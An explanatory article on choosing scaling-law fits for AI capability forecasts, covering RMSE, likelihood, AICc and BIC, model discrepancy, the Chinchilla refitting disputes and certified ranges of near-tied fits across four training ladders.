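# Choosing scaling-law fits by likelihood and model discrepancy rather than RMSE in AI capability forecasts

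## What is fitted, and what RMSE, likelihood and discrepancy measure

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that gives a model's loss or benchmark score from its training compute, number of parameters or amount of training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers of large language models use scaling laws to choose a model's size and the amount of training data before the full training run. Forecasters use them to estimate what future systems will be able to do. Both groups extrapolate from small runs to a much larger one.

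In 2026, Marin, an open project that trains language models, fitted a curve to small runs and registered in advance a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, which trained a model with about 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss. The predicted run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, a ratio called the extrapolation factor.

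One success of this kind does not show that the method is reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed a synthetic set of training runs and found two curves that both came within 1% of the lowest attainable fitting loss. At 300 times the training range, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6. Such curves are near-tied fits, meaning that their errors on the observed runs differ too little for the data to separate them. A researcher who keeps the curve with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE) is then choosing almost at random. Two possible statistical remedies are to compare the candidates by likelihood, or to fit them together with an explicit term for the formula's own error, called its discrepancy. Whether either helps depends on what these quantities measure, and likelihood in its simplest form measures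 the same thing as RMSE.

### The runs and the formula

Mlodozeniec and Frei divide building a scaling law into four stages. Researchers design a recipe (such as the architecture, data mixture and learning rates for each size), train models across a range of sizes, evaluate each one on a target metric, and fit a formula to the resulting pairs of scale and loss. The set of runs is called a scaling ladder, and it is usually short. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers. Among the papers that reported their number of data points, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. The survey also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a fitted law stays accurate.

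The loss is normally the cross-entropy on held-out text: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lower is better. The most widely used formula for it comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, whose numerical estimates later researchers disputed:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N stands for the model's parameter count and D for the amount of training data, measured in tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The five numbers to estimate are E, A, B, α and β.

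A version in compute alone follows from this. Training a standard model costs roughly C = 6ND operations, so a fixed budget C forces a trade between parameters and tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising over N gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best split the two terms therefore stay in a constant ratio, and both shrink as the same power of compute:

L(C) = E + G·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

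where G is a constant that absorbs A, B and the factor of 6. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the same curve with L∞ for the floor E. If α and β were both 0.3, γ would be 0.15. Ten times the compute would then remove about 29% of the reducible loss (the part above E), and 300 times the compute about 57%. The one-variable curve presupposes that every run splits its budget in the optimal way, or at least in a consistent one. A run with far too many parameters for its data lies above it.

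### Why RMSE and the Gaussian likelihood agree

Write y_i for the observed loss of run i, and r_i for its residual, the observed loss minus the fitted one. With n runs,

RMSE = √[(r_1² + … + r_n²)/n]

In-sample RMSE is computed on the runs used in the fit, and held-out RMSE on other runs. Least squares picks the parameters with the lowest in-sample RMSE. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) used this method to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws.

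The likelihood is the probability density that a model, including its assumptions about noise, assigns to the data. Suppose that each observed loss equals the formula's value plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and one common variance σ². The log-likelihood is then

ln ℓ = −(n/2) ln(2πσ²) − (r_1² + … + r_n²)/(2σ²)

Nobody knows σ² beforehand, so one chooses the value that maximises this expression, which is the mean squared residual, RMSE². Putting it back in turns the last term into −n/2, whatever the formula, and leaves

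ln ℓ_max = constant − n ln(RMSE)

The constant depends only on n, so two formulas with the same number of parameters, fitted to the same runs, rank in the same order by maximised likelihood as by RMSE. Switching from one measure to the other in this setting therefore changes neither the chosen curve nor the forecast.

The likelihood does add a scale for judging differences in RMSE. If one formula's RMSE is 1% higher than another's, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.6 with 50 runs, which is very weak evidence, and about 11 with 245. The likelihood does not clearly resolve Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic near-tie either. Their fitting loss is not plain squared error, but if it were, a 1% gap in loss would mean a 0.5% gap in RMSE and, with 50 runs, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

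For the ordering itself to change, something in the assumptions has to change. There are several candidates.

Researchers can measure the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by repeating runs with different random seeds. With σ known, the log-likelihood is a constant minus n·RMSE²/(2σ²). Formulas with the same number of parameters still rank in the same order as they do by RMSE, but the RMSE can now be compared with σ, and an RMSE of twice the measured σ is a sign of error in the formula itself. When σ is unknown, it is estimated from the residuals, so error in the formula is counted as noise.

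The variances may also be unequal. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched at random over hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million, so poor tuning most easily spoils the smallest runs. A likelihood that gives those runs a larger variance divides each squared residual by its own σ_i². The large runs then count for more, which can reverse the RMSE ranking of two fits.

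Errors may be correlated, which neither RMSE nor the independent Gaussian likelihood takes into account. Shuffling the residuals among the runs changes neither, even though a smooth arc of residuals from small runs to large suggests a systematic error rather than random scatter. Correlation also affects how much evidence the data provide. Choshen and colleagues found that adding intermediate checkpoints from each training run improved their predictions considerably, but twenty checkpoints from one run are not twenty independent observations, and a likelihood that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in the fit.

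The noise need not be Gaussian. Scaling-law papers commonly fit with a Huber loss on the logarithm of the loss. The Huber loss grows quadratically for residuals up to 0.001 (about 0.1% of the loss) and linearly after that. It corresponds to noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a single bad run shifts the fitted curve less, and it can rank formulas differently from RMSE.

### What an extra parameter has to earn

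Formulas with different numbers of parameters are another matter. Adding a parameter to a formula can never raise the lowest attainable in-sample RMSE, so RMSE alone always favours the larger of two nested formulas. Information criteria correct for this by a penalty. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, give the standard ones, in which K is the number of estimated parameters and lower scores are better:

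AIC = −2 ln ℓ_max + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = −2 ln ℓ_max + K ln n

K includes the noise variance, so the five-parameter loss formula has K = 6. With Gaussian errors, −2 ln ℓ_max equals 2n ln(RMSE) plus a constant. Adding a parameter therefore lowers AIC if RMSE falls by more than a fraction 1 − e^(−1/n). For BIC, the fraction is 1 − e^(−(ln n)/(2n)). The table gives the required fall when a formula goes from five curve parameters to six.

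| Runs in the fit | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 245 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

These thresholds are low for a ladder of ordinary length, except under AICc with very few runs. Burnham and Anderson advise using AICc unless n/K exceeds about 40 for the largest model being compared. A six-parameter curve would need about 280 runs to meet that condition, so AICc is the proper default for nearly all scaling ladders. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) uses AICc to compare a plain power law, a power law with a floor and two power laws with a smooth break.

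A slightly better score is also only weak evidence for a formula. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a model within 2 points of the best score still has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none. For two formulas of equal size, a 10-point gap requires an RMSE about 10.5% higher with 50 runs, or 2% higher with 245. When the near-tied curves are two parameter settings of the same formula, as in the synthetic example, the penalties cancel and the criteria have no bearing on the choice.

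A deeper limitation comes from how AIC is derived. Akaike showed that the maximised log-likelihood overstates, by about K on average, the log-likelihood that the fitted model would reach on a fresh sample from the same process. AIC subtracts that excess, so it estimates predictive accuracy on a second ladder with the same range of sizes. It does not estimate accuracy on a run 300 times larger.

BIC has a different origin, as an approximation to Bayesian model comparison. The Bayesian quantity is the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters:

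p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

where M is the formula with its noise model and θ its parameters. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that one integrates over the parameters here and does not maximise. A formula with many parameter values that fit badly pays for them in the average, so no separate penalty is necessary. The price is dependence on the prior. Widen a flat prior on some exponent tenfold, into regions that the data already exclude, and the marginal likelihood drops tenfold while the fitted curve stays where it was. BIC avoids stating a prior, but Kass and Raftery point out that its error as an approximation to the log Bayes factor need not vanish even in very large samples. For the more careful approximation from which one derives BIC, they consider fewer than 5 observations per parameter worrisome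 and more than 20 usually enough. With six parameters that means 30 and 120 runs, and a typical ladder lies near the bottom of this range.

The log marginal likelihood can be read as a forecasting score because it equals the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each run, conditional on the runs before it. If the runs are ordered by size, each term scores a forecast of the next larger run. This is closer to the real task than anything in AIC, but each forecast covers only a small increase in size, and the early terms reflect the prior more than the data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) makes the related objection that the marginal likelihood can favour one model even when another, once fitted, predicts new points better.

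### Four ways for a forecast to miss

A forecast can be wrong because of noise, uncertain parameters, a wrong formula, or a change in the training recipe. Likelihood and discrepancy address some of these much more than others.

Noise is the variation between runs that differ only by chance, such as in their random seed. Choshen and colleagues cite reported variation of up to 3.5% in loss across restarts, and treat about 4% as the lowest error one can typically expect from a scaling law. Marin's 0.2% suggests that a tightly controlled recipe can do much better. Poor tuning is often mistaken for noise, but it can only raise the loss, and it does so most for small models. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, no scaling law was visible with 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256.

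Even with the right formula, a finite ladder of runs leaves the parameters uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples, each of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but separated further out, mostly because the estimates of the irreducible loss E varied wildly. Small runs have losses far above E, so they provide little information about its value. Errors in the exponent γ also affect the forecast. If E and the fitted loss of the largest small run are held fixed, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the predicted reducible loss by about 6% at an extrapolation factor of 300. A likelihood can express this uncertainty as a range of parameter values, provided that one keeps the range instead of reporting only the maximum-likelihood values.

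The formula itself may be wrong. For a fixed amount of data, the additive formula predicts that loss keeps falling as N grows, but real networks much too large for their data can overfit and get worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats systematic residuals as a sign that the formula may be missing something, such as a change of regime or an effect of the data mixture. Standard error bars don't account for this possibility. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a simulation, modelled on the Pythia family of language models, in which nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares had a joint coverage of only 61% at scales beyond the fitted range. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals.

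A changed recipe is the hardest to treat statistically, because the large run then follows a different curve from the small ones. Choshen and colleagues found large differences between model families in all five parameters of the loss formula. When they borrowed the constants for model size from earlier work, their prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family was off by 37% when fitted to models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% when fitted to models of up to 30 billion. New data, a new architecture or a new learning-rate schedule can each change the curve, and no statistic computed only on runs with the old recipe will detect the change.

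A discrepancy term accounts for error in the formula itself. The model becomes y(x) = L(x; θ) + δ(x) + ε, where y(x) is the observation at scale x, L is the formula, ε is noise, and δ(x) is the systematic difference between reality and the formula at its best parameter values. Bayesian calibration uses the data and prior assumptions to infer a probability distribution over θ, and over δ where the model includes it. The ordinary fit is the special case in which δ is zero everywhere, so any systematic misfit counts as noise. Allowing δ to differ from zero is better because it acknowledges that the formula may be wrong, but the forecast needs the value of δ at the scale of the large run, and the only runs available to estimate it are small.

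When several curves fit a ladder of smaller runs about equally well, comparing them by likelihood or calibrating them with a discrepancy term is useful if it predicts the large run better than choosing the curve with the lowest RMSE. If the central forecast does not improve, either method can still be useful if its intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

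## The Chinchilla loss formula and its refitting

The Chinchilla formula came out of a disagreement about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size for a budget C grows as C^0.73, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this rule when they built large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

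Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted scaling laws to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind and found that model size and data should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. After a 300-fold increase in compute, the earlier exponent of 0.73 gives a model 3.7 times as large as the new exponent of 0.50 does. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

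### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's group had not matched to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the 2020 result and then removing the differences between the two studies one at a time. They used over 900 runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They aimed to reproduce an exponent of 0.88, the 2020 study's value before a batch-size correction lowered it to 0.73. The changes in the table are cumulative, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

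| Change | What it concerns | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020 setup) | | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | Curve | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | Recipe | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | Recipe | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | Recipe | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first change is to count the compute used by the final layer, which produces the prediction over the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, which understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, and so changes the curve's slope. The other changes concern training. The 2020 warmup, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train for longer than was otherwise optimal to get past it. The fixed batch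 of about half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred optimiser steps. Learning-rate decay, originally suspected as the cause, mattered little.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and excluding embedding parameters, and obtained coefficients close to Kaplan's. The same loss surface can therefore yield either exponent, depending on which parameters are counted and the range of model sizes.

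Goodness of fit did not reveal any of these problems. Every power law in the table has an R² above 0.99, and on OpenWebText2 the exponents 0.864 and 0.518 both come with an R² of 0.998. The handicap from a long warmup or a large batch shrinks smoothly as models grow, so a power law with the wrong exponent can still fit the points closely. A likelihood for the same points depends on the same small residuals, so it would not have revealed the problems either. Extrapolation was more informative. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated the loss well in the tuned experiment and poorly in the others. One further run, at about three times the largest compute budget of the main experiments, fell on the tuned trend.

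### Fitting the formula with a Huber loss

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways. They read the lowest loss at each compute level off their training curves (exponent 0.50), fitted parabolas to runs of equal compute (0.49), and fitted the five-parameter formula to all final losses (0.46). Forecasters use the third method because it gives a loss for any combination of size and data.

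It starts from the logarithm of each observed loss. The residual r is the logarithm of the formula's value minus that of the observation, so r = 0.01 means an error of about 1% whatever the loss. The search runs over ln A, ln B and ln E, which keeps all three constants positive, and over α and β. Each residual then goes through the Huber function with threshold δ = 0.001:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

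The objective is the sum of H over all runs. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that follows the gradient and keeps a running estimate of the curvature. L-BFGS can get stuck in a local minimum, so they started it from every point on a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five parameters and kept the best result.

Minimising this sum is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation with a noise density proportional to exp(−H(r)/s), for a fixed scale s. This density is Gaussian near zero and has exponential tails, like a Laplace distribution. Typical residuals in these data are about 0.5%, five times the threshold, so nearly every run lies on the linear part of H and the fit comes close to minimising the average absolute error. A run that misses by 2% adds a little over 4 times as much to the loss as one that misses by 0.5%, compared with 16 times as much when minimising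 RMSE.

Hoffmann and colleagues report that larger thresholds made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs poorly, while smaller ones did not change the predictions. Held-out error on larger runs therefore determined the noise assumption, which seems appropriate for a forecasting tool. The robust loss may also be masking a flaw in the formula, since the low-compute runs had the larger residuals and the fit treated many of them as outliers. Hoffmann and colleagues also observed slight curvature in the best loss as compute grows, which makes projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones, but they left this for future work.

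The noise assumption affects both the fitted parameters and the forecast. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP. Squared error on the raw loss gave E = 1.905 and β = 0.459, and a Huber loss gave E = 1.827 and β = 0.408. The exponent for model size barely changed (0.567 against 0.557). For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, at nearly 600 times the largest compute in the fit, the squared-error fit predicts a loss of 2.02 and the Huber fit predicts 1.98, a 2% gap that is ten times the error of Marin's forecast.

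### What the 2024 reanalysis found

The third method implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, even though its estimate of 0.46 was close to the other two. The other methods implied about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI investigated why. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. They converted the plot to a vector format, then read each run's model size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. The colour scale has 256 steps, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

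This gave 245 runs. Five of them had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than runs of similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit and followed the published procedure on the remaining 240. They obtained standard errors by bootstrapping, refitting the formula to 4,000 random resamples of the data.

| Parameter | Published, unrounded | Refit | Standard error |
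|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refitted values of A, B and α are each compatible with the published ones, but E and β are each about four standard errors away. A joint test, which measures the distance between the two parameter sets relative to the bootstrap covariance, gives p < 10^−48.

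Rounding caused part of the misfit. The body of the 2022 paper gives β as 0.28, and the more precise 0.2849 appears only in comments in its source file. With 10^11 training tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. Once Besiroglu and colleagues restored the missing digits, the residuals of the published fit and of their own no longer looked very different on a plot, so someone checking by eye or by a single average error could have stopped investigating.

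They then ran a likelihood-ratio test, using the density that the Huber loss implies and letting its scale vary freely. The log-likelihood was 562 for the rounded published parameters, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. The density is almost a Laplace distribution, so these values correspond to average absolute errors of about 1.8%, 0.56% and 0.47%. The last two errors are both very small, but the second is about a fifth higher than the third, which over 240 runs adds up to 42 units of log-likelihood, with p of about 10^−16. Errors shared between runs would weaken this evidence. Even if the 240 runs carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, though, a difference of some 10 units would remain, so these two fits are not nearly tied, unlike the pair that Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed.

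The average absolute error ranks the three parameter sets in the same order, but the likelihood showed that the gap was too large to be due to chance, so the published values could not be the optimum of the objective used to fit them. A lead author on the 2022 study confirmed that its code had averaged the Huber terms over the runs instead of summing them, which made the objective so small that L-BFGS stopped before it had converged.

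The same fault made the published 80% interval for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 2,500 times as many runs, some 600,000 in all. In the original bootstrap, the optimiser had also stopped early on every resample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting points and their spread understated the uncertainty.

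The refit changes forecasts more than the in-sample difference would lead one to expect. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the published parameters give a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97, a gap of almost 3%. The refit also brings the recommended ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. At 10^26 FLOP and beyond, however, the refit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

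The refit's average error of 0.47% is close to what the colour scale can resolve, so the residuals are a poor measure of the true noise between runs. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post on the first version of the reanalysis, reported errors in the data extraction, but the original team's confirmation makes it unlikely that the diagnosis depends on them. The five excluded runs are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to use the formula. Putting them back moves β from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89, and raises the standard error of B to five times B itself. The additive formula fits runs with very little data badly, and even a robust loss does not fully protect the estimates from them. The likelihood exposed a bad optimum of the formula, but this does not show that the formula is right.

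### How much of the advice survives

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, asked whether practitioners could still rely on the 20-to-1 ratio. They first found another error in the 2022 paper, whose model sizes don't match the architectures listed beside them. The standard formula for counting parameters gives a different size for all 50 models, with an average difference of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. A variant with a larger attention term reproduces 44 of the 50 reported sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues ran Besiroglu's fitting code on the reported sizes and on those from each formula. None of the loss formula's five fitted parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per model parameter.

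They then distorted the model sizes to see which errors would overturn the result. Multiplying every size by a constant c changes A to roughly A·c^α and leaves the exponents alone, so the best ratio shifts but still does not depend on compute. Adding a constant to every size is more harmful because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Over the range they tried, α went from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Leaving embeddings out of the count is approximately an error of this kind, which is how Kaplan's choice to do so could affect the results so much. Stretching or compressing the range of sizes also made the best ratio vary with compute, while random noise mostly widened the uncertainty.

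In the multiplicative case, where every parameter count is off by the same factor, the rescaled A fits exactly as well as the old one. RMSE and likelihood are unchanged, but the recommended number of tokens per parameter is different. No check on residuals can detect this mistake, so finding it requires an independent count of the parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that the allocation advice is robust, but their result is less reassuring for forecasting the loss itself. Near the best allocation, moderate errors in the ratio of parameters to tokens barely change the loss, whereas an error in E, the irreducible loss, directly changes the forecast. Their tests also distort only the model sizes and assume that the additive formula is correct.

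### Parabolas fitted to exact data

The refit agrees with Hoffmann's second method, but this is less reassuring because that method is itself biased. DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have all used it. It involves training models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, fitting a parabola to loss against log N for each budget, and taking the parabola's lowest point as the best size. The exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the log of the best size against the log of the budget.

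Czech and colleagues applied the method to noiseless synthetic losses computed from the Chinchilla formula and still got the wrong scaling law, because the loss curve is lopsided. Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the true best size. At a fixed budget, the loss above E is P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw), where P and Q are the model-size and data terms at the optimum. The minimum at w = 0 requires αP = βQ. The second derivative there is αP(α + β) and the third is αP(β² − α²), so the curve is lopsided unless α = β. A parabola's third derivative is zero, so it can't match this asymmetry, and its lowest point shifts away from N*. When α is greater than β, as in the published fit, the shift is towards models that are too large and datasets that are too small.

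The shift depends on α, β and the spacing of the model sizes, and is the same at every budget, so it leaves the fitted exponent correct but biases the constant in front of it. Czech and colleagues fitted budgets of 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^24. The predicted number of tokens was 0.3% too low with sizes from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% too low with sizes from one sixteenth to sixteen times. On a surface with α three times β, the wider range gave an error of 23%. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the work, reports that with sizes from one eighth to eight times the optimum, the method predicts 3.92 trillion tokens where the Chinchilla formula requires 4.04 trillion.

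In practice, experimenters also do not know where to centre their runs. The exponent is still right if the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, but if the centre drifts as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with the extrapolation factor. A drift up to three times the optimal token count produced errors of up to 12% on the Chinchilla surface and 35% on the lopsided one. Since these data have no noise, the residuals are entirely model discrepancy, and more runs of the same design do not reduce it.

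Czech and colleagues digitised the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. At the budget of its largest model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula. They estimated the resulting waste at 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal, and a simulation with such exponents and a strong drift wasted only 0.2%, so the biases they simulated do not explain most of the gap. When they removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were almost flat, the two methods nearly agreed. The design of the runs therefore seems to have caused most of the waste, though the estimate of waste assumes that the direct fit is correct.

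Direct fitting can also go wrong, as the early-stopped optimiser showed. Czech and colleagues note that over half of the papers surveyed by Li and colleagues do not fully specify their optimiser, loss function or starting values. To see how much these choices matter, Czech and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the lopsided surface with drifting centres and ran each method 9,216 times. The worst error in the exponent a was 716% for parabolas and 296% for a direct fit from a single random start. Squared error on the raw loss, which matches the Gaussian noise, had a worst case of 74%, even with a grid of starting points. The Chinchilla version, which uses logarithms of both the parameters and the loss, assumes slightly the wrong noise but had a worst case of 44%.

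The correct likelihood did slightly better in a typical run but worse in the worst run, mainly because its search did not use the logarithmic parameters. In the five-parameter search, the largest curvature is about 3.5 × 10^11 times the smallest, so an optimiser can stop long before A and B converge. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares solves for those three exactly. Searching over only α and β cuts the curvature ratio to about 11 and, with the same squared-error likelihood, reduced the worst error to 34%.

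## Four sets of training runs where near-tied fits disagree

Each error in the Chinchilla refitting had a cause that could be found and fixed, such as an optimiser that stopped early. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that even after such fixes, a well-optimised fit can be one of many that match the small runs about equally well but predict different results for the large one. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for data that many different models explain about equally well.

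### Why near-tied fits spread apart

Let F(θ) be the fitting loss at parameter values θ, here the average Huber loss on logarithms that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, and let F_min be its lowest value. For a tolerance ε, the set of near-tied fits is

S_ε = {θ : F(θ) ≤ F_min + ε}

Fitting software returns one of the near-tied fits. Which one it returns depends on the grid of starting points and the optimiser's settings, and papers differ widely in both.

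The set is usually long, thin and curved, because a higher floor E can be offset by a smaller power-law term with a steeper exponent. Take a ladder whose largest run used compute C₀ and whose smallest used a hundredth of that, and compare two curves:

L₁ = 1.700 + 0.900·(C/C₀)^(−0.15)

L₂ = 2.008 + 0.592·(C/C₀)^(−0.20)

Within the ladder, the two curves never differ by more than 0.9%. At 300 times C₀ they predict losses of 2.08 and 2.20, a gap of 5.5%. With still more compute, both power-law terms fade and the gap in loss approaches 0.31, the difference between the two floors. The disagreement looks larger in terms of compute. The first curve reaches a loss of 2.20 at about 52 times C₀ and the second at 300 times C₀, a 5.7-fold difference.

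Mlodozeniec and Frei built their synthetic example to make this ambiguity severe. They drew ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from a curve made of two power laws, with an exponent of 0.47 for small runs and 0.33 for larger ones, and added 2% noise. They then fitted a single power law with a floor twice, starting the optimiser near a different piece of the curve each time. This produced the near-tied pair, whose fitting losses differ by less than 0.12% but whose compute estimates differ 74.6-fold at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, an extrapolation factor of 300.

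### Certifying the minimum and the range

An ordinary optimiser cannot show that no better fit exists, or that it has found the most extreme near-tied fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei show both with branch and bound, which divides the parameter space into boxes and rules out whole boxes at a time.

For a curve in compute alone, they rewrite the formula as

L(C) = E + R·q^s, with s = ln(C/C_min), R = A·C_min^(−α) and q = e^(−α)

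where C_min is the compute of the smallest run and R is that run's reducible loss. Since s is never negative at or above C_min, raising E, R or q can only raise the predicted loss. In a box that allows each parameter a range of values, the corner with the lowest values therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest. Suppose that a run had a loss of 3.00 and the two corners predict 3.06 and 3.20. Every curve in the box then misses that run by at least 2%. Averaging the Huber penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

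The search discards any box whose lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. It then cuts the most promising remaining box in half along its widest side, computes new bounds and repeats. The bounds start loose, because the parameters that suit one run may not suit another, but they tighten as the boxes shrink. When the best fit found is within ε of the lowest remaining bound, no other fit can be better by more than ε.

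The algorithm finds the highest prediction among the near-tied fits by working through the boxes in descending order of their highest prediction at the target scale. It drops boxes that lie wholly outside the near-tied set and stops when the top remaining box lies wholly inside a slightly enlarged version of that set. The same search in reverse finds the lowest prediction. Both results are guaranteed only within the parameter ranges declared at the start.

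For the synthetic ladder, each search took at most 45 seconds. The certified range of predictions at 3 × 10^23 FLOP runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the curve that generated the data gives 0.045. Even the lowest near-tied prediction is about 2.7 times the true value, because the fitted formula can represent the change of slope only as levelling off toward a floor. The certified range covers only what one formula can predict while fitting the data well, so it is not a prediction interval. If the formula is wrong, the true value can lie far outside the range.

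The minimum fitting loss corresponds to an average error of about 6% per run, whereas 2% noise alone would give about 1.6%. A researcher who had measured the noise by repeating runs would have seen that no parameter setting of this formula was adequate, but would have found nothing unusual if they had estimated the noise from the residuals instead.

### The four ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei then examined four sets of training runs from the literature. The data for the Chinchilla and Llama 3 sets were digitised from published plots, and the other two sets come from Apple and Marin.

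| Ladder | Runs used | Smallest run (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DCLM data | 149 | 1.05 × 10^18 | 3.83 × 10^22 |
| Delphi (Marin) | 81 | 3.28 × 10^18 | 3.64 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6.00 × 10^18 | 3.00 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6.00 × 10^18 | 1.00 × 10^22 |

They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula to each ladder by the standard procedure, from a grid of 3,125 starting points, and recorded the fitting loss. They then searched for other parameter values that fit at least as well by this measure and gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 training tokens per parameter. Depending on the ladder, the two resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss.

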